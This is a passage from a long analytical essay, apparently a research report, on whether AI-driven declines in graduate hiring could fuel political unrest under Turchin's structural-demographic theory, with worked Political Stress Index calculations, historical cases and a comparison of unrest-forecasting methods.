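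Standing is the hardest of the three to measure. IBISWorld's *More Degrees, Tougher Odds* mentions a December 2024 survey in which only one in eight hiring managers planned to avoid recent graduates in 2025. University participation in rich countries is at a record high, so families still seem to think a degree is worth having.

### Is it a collapse?

The data show that it has become harder for people in their early twenties to get into office work, but they do not show a collapse. Pay is stable, most young graduates have jobs, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is higher than when ChatGPT came out. There is strong evidence that hiring has fallen, but only moderate evidence that AI caused most of the fall, because the decline began before ChatGPT and is much smaller in national surveys.

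Measured the same way throughout, the American gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. That is a substantial change for eleven months, but a slower one than the headlines suggest. News reports gave the gap as 13 per cent, then 16 and then 19. The two earlier figures came from a different calculation that adjusted for conditions at each firm.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a far more dramatic forecast in May 2025, when he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the previous version of the payroll study, quoted his warning. The closest measure in the payroll data is employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, which has fallen by about 3 per cent a year since November 2022. It would have to fall by about 14 per cent a year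 from now on to reach half its 2022 level by May 2030. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to have only a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees were already using generative AI, mostly in support functions.

Companies' expectations may prove as poor a guide to future hiring as the trend. AI solved 4.4 per cent of the problems on a set of software engineering tests in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024. Hiring changed far less, because firms need time to reorganise their work. AI systems have become much more capable since, and the payroll figures up to June 2026 mostly reflect employers' responses to older ones. A company that uses AI to speed up tasks may still want juniors, but it will have much less reason to hire them once AI can do their whole job.

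Employment among young graduates could fall steeply without mass layoffs. If employers halved their hiring of new graduates and kept it there, then within about four years employment among those aged 22 to 25 would be roughly half what it was, because nearly all of them would have entered the market under the new conditions. Assuming forty-year careers, those four cohorts are a tenth of all graduates of working age, so total graduate employment would be only 5 per cent lower. Average pay might not change. The Stanford economists now update their main results every month, and their figures for the youngest workers would show this drop years before total employment did.

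## How could AI job losses among graduates lead to unrest?

If employers stopped hiring most new graduates, the people shut out would be young, educated and able to organise, and many would have little to lose. In his 2023 essay "When A.I. Comes for the Elites", Turchin predicted that AI would therefore be far more destabilising than earlier waves of automation, which mostly replaced workers who could not easily organise.

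### Turchin's argument

Turchin begins with the example of horses, whose number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as cars and tractors spread. Horses have no social power, so they could not defend themselves, and none rebelled when they were sent to slaughter.

Men without college degrees fared worse than other Americans. Turchin blames technology only in part. He cites research that gives more weight to employers' growing power over their workers, as collective bargaining declined and labour standards weakened. In his account, both parties had also stopped representing these men by 2000, when the Democrats had become the party of the educated top tenth and the Republicans mainly served the richest 1 per cent. Discontented workers had no allies among the elites to organise them, so they could only vote for outsiders such as Donald Trump.

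AI changes this in five steps:

1. AI takes over work that people with advanced degrees trained to do, including much of the work of lawyers.
2. Many more elite aspirants fail, which adds to a surplus that already existed.
3. Some of them use their skills and connections to organise against the government, and so become counter-elites.
4. They find followers among workers whose pay has lagged behind growth for decades.
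5. A polarised government fails to respond, and the result is a revolution, a civil war or both.

Turchin expected the shock to last about a decade, until people learned to work with the new machines. He thought governments could in principle prevent the worst of it, but he had no confidence that the US government would.

The fourth step requires workers to accept the new leaders, and Turchin's own account of history gives them reasons not to. Timothy Heath of the think tank RAND applies the theory to more advanced AI in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He accepts most of the argument, but observes that workers who have long been hurt by technological progress may feel that professionals are getting what they deserve. An unemployed lawyer would have to win over people who regard lawyers as part of the problem, which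 most fail to do, although Robespierre, Lenin and Castro, all trained as lawyers, succeeded.

The fifth step relies on the record of past crises. Heath repeats the figure that about 75 per cent of past societies in this predicament suffered some sort of political collapse. But the research behind that figure covers only societies that had a crisis, so the risk for a country that merely has lagging wages and too many graduates is probably much lower.

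### Lawyers' jobs since 2023

Turchin thought recent law graduates were the greatest danger to stability in the United States. His evidence that AI would harm them was a March 2023 estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. Only office and administrative support had a higher estimate, at 46 per cent. These figures are shares of tasks, not forecasts of job losses, and the bank's economists expected AI to assist most of the affected workers rather than replace them. They also assumed that AI could do tasks only up to the middle of a seven-point scale of difficulty. AI has since gone well beyond that, so the estimate is out of date.

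Law graduates did well in the first years after the essay. According to the National Association for Law Placement, about 93 per cent of those who graduated in 2024 had a job ten months later, the highest share since its records began in 1974. But large American firms choose most of their recruits about two years before the recruits start work, so they had filled many of these jobs before ChatGPT came out. One good year also does not refute Turchin's forecast, which covers a decade.

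Lawyers are at risk because large firms hire many juniors to do research and review documents. The firms promote a few of them to partner, and the rest leave. In *From up or out to up and out*, published by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins ask what happens if AI automates the juniors' work. Firms could concentrate on more complex advice, but the big accounting firms, companies' own legal departments and new firms built around AI already compete for that work. Firms would also lose the stage at which juniors learn the job.

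Would-be lawyers do not seem deterred. The number of applicants to American law schools rose by nearly a fifth in the 2025 admissions round. If firms hire fewer junior lawyers while the new students are still in law school, the profession will have the kind of surplus that Turchin described, but later than he suggested.

### Elites who also own capital

Turchin's title treats elites as a single group that AI will hit. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), an essay by the economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman, gives a reason to divide them. In 1941 the political theorist James Burnham predicted that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class. Managers did rise, but by becoming capitalists themselves. Milanović calls the result homoploutia. He and Gilman count people who are in the richest tenth by all three of income from work, income from capital and total income.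 In the United States these people make up about 30 per cent of the richest tenth, or 3 per cent of the population, and their share has risen steadily since the early 1980s. In Mexico they make up less than 1 per cent of the population, because the rich there do not live on salaries, and successful doctors and lawyers own too little property.

The Italian version, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), reports that members of this class each receive about 20,500 dollars a year from capital alone, or more than 80,000 for a family of four. They can rely on their salaries if share prices fall and on their investments if they lose their jobs. About 60 per cent of American families have almost no income from capital. Milanović and Gilman think AI is ending the era in which the same people held the best jobs and received much of the financial income.

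A law firm partner in this class could lose the job and remain comfortable, and might even become richer if AI raises the value of the partner's shares. A new graduate with $160,000 of student debt has only a salary to hope for. For the past forty years a high salary has also been a way to acquire capital, so a graduate who never gets one loses that route into the elite.

AI could divide established elites from people who aspire to join them without turning the established elites against each other or the state. An uprising would then be less likely to succeed because, in the theory, uprisings such as Ukraine's in 2014 succeed when part of the established elite joins them. A government can more easily ignore or suppress aspirants who have no money or powerful allies.

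### An AI shock in the equations

The PSI has no measure of graduate jobs, so an AI shock can affect it only through wages, elite posts, elite numbers or the state's finances. The result depends heavily on which of these a researcher chooses. All the calculations below are illustrations, not forecasts. In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanović doubts that anyone can now predict the effects of so general a technology.

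Wages drive the rest of Turchin's model. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) expects AI to slow wage growth without causing mass unemployment. Part of the reason is that money invested in data centres, which employ very few people, is not available for factories and housing, which employ many more.

Turchin's wage equation gives a similar result. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 25 per cent, but total output grows by only 15 per cent and the population does not change. Employers need 8 per cent fewer hours of work (1.15 / 1.25 = 0.92). By Turchin's estimates, the growth in output raises real wages by about 9 per cent, and the lower demand for labour reduces them by about 13 per cent after a five-year delay. Real wages end up about 5 per cent lower. GDP per person is 15 per cent higher, so the relative wage falls from 1 to about 0.83.

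If AI raised GDP per person by a quarter and the typical wage did not change, the relative wage would fall slightly further, to 0.8. As derived earlier, a fall of that size raises the PSI by only 4 per cent at first but by 63 per cent after ten years, once low wages have let more people join the elite.

In the model, people become rich by employing cheap workers. But if companies buy AI systems instead of hiring graduates, the profits may go mainly to people who already own shares, while fewer graduates can rise through professional careers, the usual route. The equation would then show upward mobility rising when it was actually collapsing.

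Elite posts fit the idea of a graduate surplus much better. The number of posts per head, s, is in the denominator of the elite term, so cutting it by 20 per cent raises the index by 25 per cent (1 / 0.8 = 1.25), and halving it doubles the index. The effect is immediate, which suits a technology that could change hiring within a few years. But s counts only government employees, so law firms and banks could stop recruiting without changing it. To model AI job losses this way, a researcher would have to replace s with a count of the jobs that aspirants seek.

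The equation counts net upward mobility, so elite numbers, e, fall when people drop out of the elite. If a fifth of the elite lost their positions to AI, the elite term would fall by 36 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). This would lower the index, even though in the theory people who fall out of the elite are among the most likely to become counter-elites.

Average elite income can similarly stay the same while part of the elite gets poorer. Suppose an elite of 2 per cent of the population has an average income of 25 times GDP per person. Half are professionals who receive 5 times GDP per person, and half are owners who receive 45 times. If AI halves the professionals' income and the owners receive the difference, the owners' income rises to 47.5 times GDP per person. The average is still 25, so the index does not change even though half of the elite has lost half its income.

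Economic growth also makes the state look healthier. If GDP rises by a quarter and debt stays the same, the ratio of debt to GDP falls by a fifth, and so does the state term. The table shows how each shock changes the index, starting from a relative wage of 1 and stable elite numbers.

| Shock | Change in the index at first | Change after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person rises by 25%, typical wage and debt ratio unchanged | +4% | +63% |
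| The same, but growth also lowers the debt ratio | −17% | +30% |
| Elite posts fall by 20% | +25% | +25% |
| A fifth of the elite lose their positions | −36% | −36% |
| GDP per person rises by 25%, debt ratio falls and elite posts fall by 20% | +4% | +63% |

In the second row, the index takes almost four years to climb back to its starting point. A forecaster who relied on it would see pressure falling just as the first graduates failed to find work. In reality, the state's finances might not improve, since governments that depend on wage taxes could lose revenue as income shifted to capital.

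The last row probably comes closest to a rapid AI boom, because it combines fast growth, stagnant pay and fewer posts. At first the benefits of growth almost offset the loss of posts, so a large shock to graduates raises the index by only 4 per cent. The verbal theory and the index therefore give different forecasts for the first few years of AI. Turchin's essay relies on the verbal theory, in which disappointed aspirants matter because they failed, and he did not model the AI shock with the equations.

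### Machines and unrest before AI

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began to smash threshing machines, which were taking away their main winter work of threshing grain by hand. Over the following months, the Swing riots spread across much of England, with about 3,000 incidents. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth searched old newspapers for farm sale advertisements that mentioned threshing machines. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), they found that parishes with these machines were much more likely to have riots.

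Parishes with riots might have differed from calm ones in ways other than their use of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth also looked at how well the soil suited wheat, the crop for which the machines were mainly useful. Areas better suited to wheat had more machines and more unrest, which is good evidence that the machines helped to cause the riots. The effect was weaker near manufacturing towns, where labourers without winter work had other places to look for jobs.

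The riots support the idea that labour-saving machines can lead to violence, and show that people can riot without elite leaders. The outcome is also consistent with Turchin's theory, as the government suppressed the riots within months, hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. Yet the riots did influence politics. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places exposed to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament extended the vote the following year.

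People who lose work to machines today can usually vote, and most seem to have responded by voting. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Someone's present job is a poor guide to their exposure, because automation may already have pushed them out of a better one. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before the robots arrived, given their characteristics. They combined this with how easy those jobs were to automate and how quickly the country was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for other influences such as nativism and globalisation.

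In the United States, *Political Machinery* (2018), by Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, found that areas with more robots swung further towards Trump in 2016. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robots had spread less in the preceding years. Turchin's claim that workers without elite allies turned to populist candidates is therefore well supported, but none of this research links robots to revolution.

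*Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), by Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll, followed British workers from 1997 to 2017. As industries invested in computers, workers with middle and high levels of education gained economically. They also became more likely to vote, and to support the Conservatives and whichever party was in power. If their loyalty depended on those gains, AI could weaken it by reversing them. But the study measured the effects of gains, and losses need not have the opposite effect. People who have been well off for years have savings, homes and habits that a few bad years do not remove.

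### Reactions to AI so far

There is little evidence yet on how people behave politically after losing work to AI, but researchers have studied how the prospect of job losses affects political attitudes. In 2026 Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs reported in the journal *PNAS* that Europeans who expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy. In the researchers' experiments in Britain and the United States, participants who read that AI would mainly replace workers became less trusting of democracy and less willing to take part in political debate about the technology.

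The fall in trust is consistent with the theory, because distrust of the state is one of the factors multiplied together in the PSI. The fall in willingness to take part counts against it, because people who think that nothing can stop AI may withdraw from politics instead of organising. The experiment lasted only a few minutes and did not require participants to have lost a job, so it cannot show what people would do after a year without work.

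Hollywood's film and television writers are an example of educated workers who did organise. In 2023 about 11,500 of them went on strike for 148 days, partly to demand limits on AI. The agreement that ended the strike prevents studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. This fits Turchin's claim that people with skills and connections can defend themselves better than factory workers could. But the writers already had jobs and a strong union, and they wanted a contract. People who were never hired have no employer to strike against, so they would have to look for other targets.

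The most widespread protests over AI are against data centres. Data Center Watch, a research group, counted 142 local groups in 24 American states opposing them by early 2025. In February 2026, according to an essay in UnHerd, officials in Montour County, Pennsylvania, refused to rezone land for a data centre after residents warned that it would raise their electricity bills. Opponents in Arizona collected enough signatures to put the question to voters. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Republican governor of Florida, Ron DeSantis, both want to restrict data centres.

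Local objections to data centres over noise, water use and electricity prices can arise without a surplus of graduates, but they may create the alliance that the fourth step of Turchin's argument needs. A dispute over a data centre gives unemployed programmers and rural homeowners the same opponent, which a dispute over law-firm recruitment would not. So far, these objections have led to planning refusals and ballot measures.

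The essay also suggests that AI will unsettle politics faster than factory closures did, because it threatens journalists, lawyers and political staff, whose work helps legitimize institutions. These people can make themselves heard more easily than factory workers could, but they still have to persuade others, and graduates are not united. After 2008, many downwardly mobile young people in American cities joined Occupy Wall Street or campaigned for Sanders, while some young men in the 2020s have turned to the radical right. Two groups of counter-elites that hate each other could cause a lot of disorder, but they would struggle to form a single movement.

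### What could break the chain

Struggling professionals might side with the state. A hostile reviewer of Turchin's book, quoted at length by Leiter Reports, argues that such professionals fear the people below them more than those above them. They see themselves as cultural elites because of their tastes and degrees, so they respond to unrest among poorer people by supporting stronger policing and more censorship. The reviewer notes that white American graduates, who had leaned Republican for decades, favoured the Democrats by 52 to 47 per cent in 2022, and considers the Democrats the party closest to the true ruling class.

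This is a difficulty for the theory, which has no rule for predicting which side a frightened professional will take. The voting figures only weakly support the reviewer, though, because they cover all white graduates, most of whom had jobs, and voting for a mainstream party is not the same as wanting repression. Age and wealth may determine which side professionals take. A 55-year-old lawyer with a house and a pension has more to lose from disorder than a 24-year-old graduate does.

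Rich countries also have fewer young people to mobilise. When a reader of Turchin's essay raised this point, Turchin agreed that the most recent American youth bulge had peaked in the late 2010s and that the age group most prone to unrest was shrinking, but he said the youth bulge was not the most important cause of instability. In the PSI, however, the share of people in their twenties counts as much as any other factor, so a 10% fall in that share would lower the index by 10%. The same reader argued that no revolutionary movement offers Americans a hopeful picture of the future, and quoted Goldstone's later view that his 1991 book had understated the role of ideology in causing revolutions.

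If AI makes a country much richer, the government could share the gains. Milanović (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, lists three ways to do this:

- a guaranteed minimum income for people who lose their jobs
- shares in leading AI companies for every citizen, which nobody would be allowed to sell
- state ownership of AI companies, with a fund that pays out the profits to everyone

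Any of these could stop living standards from falling, which would leave counter-elites with fewer followers, but none would provide elite positions. Milanović accepts that a guaranteed income might solve the economic problem and still leave psychological or social ones. A former trainee lawyer whose state payment covered the rent might be no less resentful, and would have more time for politics. The PSI would also not reflect the benefit, because its population term counts wages and not other income.

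Heath doubts that governments would make such payments on a large scale, since wealthy elites have usually been able to block higher taxes on themselves. He is also sceptical about creating government jobs for surplus graduates, which Turchin suggested to another reader. Secure state jobs would attract still more aspirants, and rival factions might come to see control of the state as worth fighting for.

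The surplus could also shrink if fewer people enroll, as happened in American law schools after 2008. But students respond to a bad job market only after they see it, and those already on a four-year course will still graduate into it. Lower enrollment would correct the surplus only if the number of jobs settles at a new level. If AI keeps improving, each smaller class of students may face even fewer openings.

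A government could force the correction by limiting student places. According to Heath, China has restricted access to universities and even to upper secondary schools, despite fierce resistance from parents. This reduces the number of graduates, but some of those turned away will also be ambitious, and they will know that the government is responsible.

### How some societies avoided breakdown

Hoyer and colleagues studied four societies that had serious unrest but did not collapse. They conclude that the theory alone cannot explain the mild outcomes. The actions of people in power after the unrest began seem to have mattered most.

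England is the most relevant case, because it also had a growing number of graduates. University enrolment rose sharply after 1750 and peaked in the mid-nineteenth century. Mass protests for the vote and better working conditions began at Peterloo in 1819, where soldiers killed several people. Parliament extended the vote in 1832 and again in 1867, and passed labour laws in between. Millions of people emigrated, which gave some frustrated aspirants a career in the colonies. Emigration cannot fully explain England's lower level of political violence, since Ireland lost a larger share of its people and had more violence. The state also had enough money to pay for its reforms.

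In the United States, some of the richest beneficiaries of the old system came to support change. The banker J. P. Morgan encouraged President Theodore Roosevelt to mediate in the coal strike of 1902. John D. Rockefeller Jr. began to promote elected worker representatives after a bloody conflict at Colorado mines he partly owned. Henry Ford doubled his factory workers' pay in 1914. High income taxes also slowed the growth of the elite by reducing the largest fortunes. So did leading universities, which tightened admissions in the 1920s, largely to exclude people because of their class or ethnic background.

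Russia had less success. Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs despite opposition from many nobles, but made them compensate their former owners. Unrest died down for a time. Members of a small radical group, which included disaffected intellectuals and impoverished nobles, assassinated Alexander in 1881, and revolution followed in 1917. Hoyer and colleagues think reforms last when a large part of the elite supports them and later governments extend them. They also find that elites are least willing to give anything up when reform would be easiest, because that is when they are gaining most.

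Four cases chosen for their mild outcomes cannot prove that reform prevented something worse. Hoyer and colleagues admit that the pressures may have been lower, or combined in a less dangerous way. All four states had also recently expanded by conquest, which gave them land and revenue to distribute. To separate these causes, researchers would need to study societies that tried similar reforms and broke down anyway. Qing China may be one example. Before the Taiping rebellion, it let more candidates pass its civil service exams without creating more posts for them.

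The reforms that worked were mostly meant for labourers, peasants and the poor. Administering them created some new posts for educated people, though Hoyer and colleagues are unsure how much that helped. If they are right about the other cases, a government facing an AI shock might do more to prevent unrest by raising ordinary wages than by finding careers for lawyers, because disappointed lawyers would then have fewer people to lead.

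Time may be the greater problem. England's reforms took almost fifty years and the American ones about thirty, while Turchin estimated that the AI shock would take about ten. A government would need support from elites, including the owners of AI companies and their shareholders, who stand to gain most during those ten years.

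## Could these indicators forecast unrest better than simpler methods?

A forecast of unrest is useful only if it is more accurate than simpler methods, such as assuming that each country will stay as calm or as turbulent as it has recently been. Comparing the Political Stress Index (PSI) with these methods requires forecasts that outsiders can score.

### What a forecast has to state

Outsiders can score a forecast if it names an event, a place, a period and a probability. Turchin's 2010 letter named places and a decade, but it did not define the event or give a probability. A complete forecast might give France a 30 per cent chance of more than 20 riot deaths in 2028, as counted by a named database. One result can hardly prove such a forecast wrong, because a 30 per cent chance allows for either outcome. But if a forecaster gives many events a 30 per cent chance, about three in ten should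 happen.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80 per cent to an event that happened scores 0.04 for it, and one who gave it 30 per cent scores 0.49.

Forecasts of serious unrest are hard to get right because the base rate, which is how often the event happens in general, is low. Suppose that serious unrest begins in 5 per cent of country-years, where a country-year is one country observed for one year. An indicator gives a warning before 80 per cent of these cases, but also in 20 per cent of the calm country-years. In 1,000 country-years, the results would be:

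| | Unrest begins | No unrest begins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No warning | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 warnings are right, about 17 per cent. A forecaster who never gave a warning would be right 95 per cent of the time but would be useless, so the percentage of correct forecasts is a poor measure of their quality.

The warning is still informative, because it raises the probability of unrest from 5 to 17 per cent, and its absence lowers the probability to 1.3 per cent. A forecaster who used these two probabilities would have a Brier score of 0.043, about a tenth better than the 0.048 from forecasting 5 per cent every time. A forecaster who treated every warning as certain unrest and every other year as certain calm would score 0.2, about four times as bad as ignoring the indicator.

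Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct warnings more than catching the remaining outbreaks would. If the indicator caught all 50 outbreaks, 21 per cent of its warnings would be right. If it still caught 40 but gave false alarms in only 5 per cent of calm years, 46 per cent would be right. This is a problem for a theory in which pressure builds for decades, because the indicator may stay high through many calm years and give false alarms in each.

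### The record of rival methods

Goldstone also helped build one of the strongest rivals to structural-demographic theory, a forecasting model for the Political Instability Task Force, which is a CIA-funded research group. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues described the model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). They counted civil wars, genocides and sudden losses of democracy or central authority, and found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003. Instability therefore began in only 1.9 per cent of the roughly 7,500 country-years they studied.

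Their model has just four variables: the type of political regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. They compared 117 outbreaks with 351 calm country-years from the same regions and years. The model classified just over 80 per cent of both groups correctly two years ahead, and 75 per cent four years ahead.

A quarter of the cases in that sample were outbreaks, so about 60 per cent of the model's warnings in it were right. The researchers then tested the model on data they had not used to build it, forecasting outbreaks in every country from 1995 to 2004 from earlier data alone. The model put 18 of the 21 outbreaks in the fifth of country-years it rated riskiest, but that fifth also included 233 calm country-years, so only 7 per cent of the warnings were right. The model distinguished outbreaks from calm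 cases as well as before, and its warnings were much less reliable only because outbreaks are so much rarer in the world than in the sample.

Goldstone and colleagues also tested public debt, inequality, urbanisation and demography, which are close to the PSI's ingredients. None was significant once the four variables were in the model. This is evidence against the index, but it is not decisive because they did not test the number of elite aspirants. They also matched each outbreak with calm countries in the same region and year, so they could have missed a pressure rising across a whole region.

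The strongest warning sign in their model was conflict between elites. In some partial democracies, rival blocs compete without compromise for control of the state, which the researchers call factionalism. The odds of instability in these countries were more than 30 times those in full autocracies. This supports the theory's claim that divided elites are dangerous, but it does not show that a surplus of aspirants divides them. It also suggests that a forecaster might do better to measure the division directly.

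*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power varied a great deal over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the decade the original researchers had used for their test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explain only part of the decline. Models of non-violent uprisings and armed conflict had similar problems, and Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. If so, even a very good result in one decade is weak evidence of how well a model will do in the next, and this applies to the 2010 forecast too.

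Other systems forecast deaths in armed conflict. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, publishes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. For 2026, PRIO forecast about 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, more than in any other country. Anyone can check that number against the published count.

VIEWS also runs competitions between research teams. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that most models in the first competition did worse than a rule that forecast no change. Even sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks of conflict in places that had been peaceful. According to PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, combining the models' forecasts gave significantly better predictions than the average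 single model.

For the second competition, Hegre and colleagues asked teams to forecast a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In 87 per cent of country-months nobody dies in armed conflict, so the best single guess is nearly always zero, even where there is a small chance of a war. Teams could submit up to 1,000 simulated outcomes for each country and month. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes one of the scoring measures, which depends on how many of these outcomes fall in the same band as the real death toll (0, 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and so on up to more than 1,000). If all 1,000 do, the penalty is almost zero. If only ten do, it is about 6.5, and if none does, about 10. On this measure, a team that gave a small chance to a war that then broke out does better than one that ruled it out.

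People can also forecast without a model. In the early 2010s, US intelligence ran a tournament called ACE, in which volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of possible events. Governments have since used similar methods. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) mentions Britain's Cosmic Bazaar and a RAND project that advises the US government. According to slides by the consultancy Parus Analytics, the best forecasters, called superforecasters, are 80 to 85 per cent accurate on questions that look 6 to 12 months ahead, about the same as the Task Force model. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because tournament questions cover many subjects and the events they ask about are not equally rare.

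Forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster on subjects where expertise gave no advantage, and nobody has shown whether unrest is one of them.

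The closest parallel to Turchin's forecast comes from Richard Cincotta, who studies how the age of a population affects politics. In 2007, Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council forecast which countries would become or cease to be liberal democracies between 2010 and 2020. They expected a country to have its best chance of being a liberal democracy when its median age is between about 26 and 40, because it then has many workers relative to dependants. Like Turchin, they used slowly changing variables to forecast over a whole decade, but unlike him, they named small groups of countries and used Freedom House's annual ratings as an independent measure.

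Cincotta (2021), in *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy*, reviewed the results. Most regional experts had dismissed the forecast that at least one of five North African countries would become a liberal democracy, but Tunisia did so in 2014. It was the only country of more than five million people to gain this status and keep it to the end of the decade. The experts had found the same forecast plausible for Ecuador, Colombia and Venezuela, but it failed. In West Africa, Cincotta expected Benin, Ghana and Mali to lose the status, and all but Ghana did. Tunisia's success ended in 2021, when its president dismissed the government.

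Cincotta did not foresee the weakening of several older democracies, including the United States. The forecasts for Egypt also relied on United Nations birth-rate projections that proved too low. Slow-changing variables such as birth rates are easier to project than riots, but the projections can still be wrong.

| Method | Outcome | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force model | civil war, genocide, loss of democracy or central authority | 2 years | caught 18 of 21 outbreaks, with 7% of warnings right; less accurate after 2004 |
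| VIEWS | deaths in armed conflict | up to 3 years | most models in the first competition lost to "no change" |
| Superforecasters | many specific events | 6 to 12 months | 80–85% accurate |
| Cincotta's age-structure forecasts | gain or loss of liberal democracy | 10 years | right in North Africa, wrong in South America, nearly right in West Africa |
| PSI | riots, demonstrations, political violence | about 10 years | right about the direction in the 2010s; unknown rate of false alarms |

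The PSI has the longest lead time of these methods apart from Cincotta's, but it forecasts the most vaguely defined outcome and is the only method without a published record in countries that stayed calm. On this evidence it has not forecast unrest better than simpler methods, though the comparison is limited because they mostly forecast different things.

### Rich democracies

The people most exposed to AI live mainly in rich countries, where the rival models are little help in forecasting unrest. Goldstone and colleagues classed every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a full democracy. Their model therefore treats the regimes of France, Japan and the United States as identical, and all three countries have low infant mortality. None of the 21 outbreaks it was tested on happened in western Europe or North America. Its full list of outbreaks since 1955 does include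 France in 1958, when the Fourth Republic fell, and the conflict in Northern Ireland from 1971. Riots and marches like those of the 2010s were too mild to count.

The model could still register a serious decline in a rich country. If the country moved from full democracy to partial democracy with factionalism, its odds of instability would rise about fourteenfold. But experts would have to notice and record the change, and by then much of the damage might already have happened.

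ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes a system that forecasts the number of violent events in every country for the next six four-week periods and publishes its accuracy each week. It covers battles, explosions and violence against civilians, but not riots or protests. A better comparison for protest is a model by Hlatshwayo and Redl, described in *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), a study of roadblocks in Bolivia. The model used hundreds of social and economic indicators to predict unrest one year ahead. Its most reliable predictors were earlier unrest, rising food prices and the spread of mobile phones, none of which is in the PSI.

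No rival method specialises in forecasting riots and political violence in rich democracies over five to ten years, so the PSI could fill that gap. These forecasts are also the hardest to check. Thirty rich democracies observed for ten years give 300 country-years. If serious breakdown begins in one country-year in 200, we can expect only one or two cases, too few to tell whether a method works or was just lucky.

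### The indicators one by one

An indicator can help forecast unrest only if it is updated often enough, shifts before unrest does, and keeps its meaning as the economy changes. Some of the main candidates meet these conditions better than others, and AI would distort several of these indicators.

Graduate underemployment data come out every quarter in the United States, which is often enough for forecasting. But the American rate was about as high in the calm 1990s as in the turbulent years since 2010, so it would not have helped predict the turbulence. Changes in who is out of work may matter more. Egypt's overall unemployment rate would not have helped predict its revolution either, because, as Turchin and colleagues note, it changed little between 1990 and 2010. Over roughly the same period, the share of Egyptians in their twenties with a degree rose from 2.5 to nearly 10 per cent. By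 2010, on the eve of the revolution, more than 40 per cent of the unemployed were graduates.

AI could also change what underemployment figures measure. If it let people without degrees do graduate jobs, fewer workers would say their occupation requires a degree, and graduates in those occupations would count as underemployed without changing jobs. A graduate who lost a job to AI and found no other would not count as underemployed. Payroll figures on how many young people employers hire into graduate jobs avoid both problems and come out monthly, but they go back only a few years, so nobody knows whether changes in them precede unrest.

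The relative wage is an annual figure in the American index, where it turned down around 1960, half a century before the protests of the 2010s. It did move first, but by so much that it could not have told anyone when to expect trouble. AI creates a further problem, because GDP could soar while wages stagnate or fall. Consider two countries that start with a relative wage of 1:

| | Real wage | GDP per person | Relative wage |
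|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | falls by 5% | rises by 15% | 0.83 |
| Country B | rises by 5% | rises by 27% | 0.83 |

Workers in A are poorer than those in B, but the relative wage is the same in both. Turchin's theory is compatible with this if people judge their position by comparing themselves with the rich. If they compare themselves with their own past, A is in far more danger of unrest. The distinction mattered less during past decades of slow growth, because a falling relative wage usually meant that pay was barely growing. Forecasters should therefore report both real and relative wages, and include government payments if these start to replace pay.

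The theory relies most on the number of aspirants per elite post, which no statistical office counts, so researchers have used law students and candidates for Congress as substitutes. The ratio is also misleading when people stop enrolling. Suppose that 1,000 graduates a year compete for 200 posts, so 800 miss out. AI cuts the posts to 100, and a few years later only 500 students still try. The ratio remains five to one, and the number who miss out each year has fallen to 400. The pressure could seem to have eased, even though the people who failed earlier are still there and another 400 join them every year. The figures also leave out the 500 who never enrolled, some of whom may be just as disappointed. A running total of those who missed out in the past ten years would be a better measure than the annual ratio.

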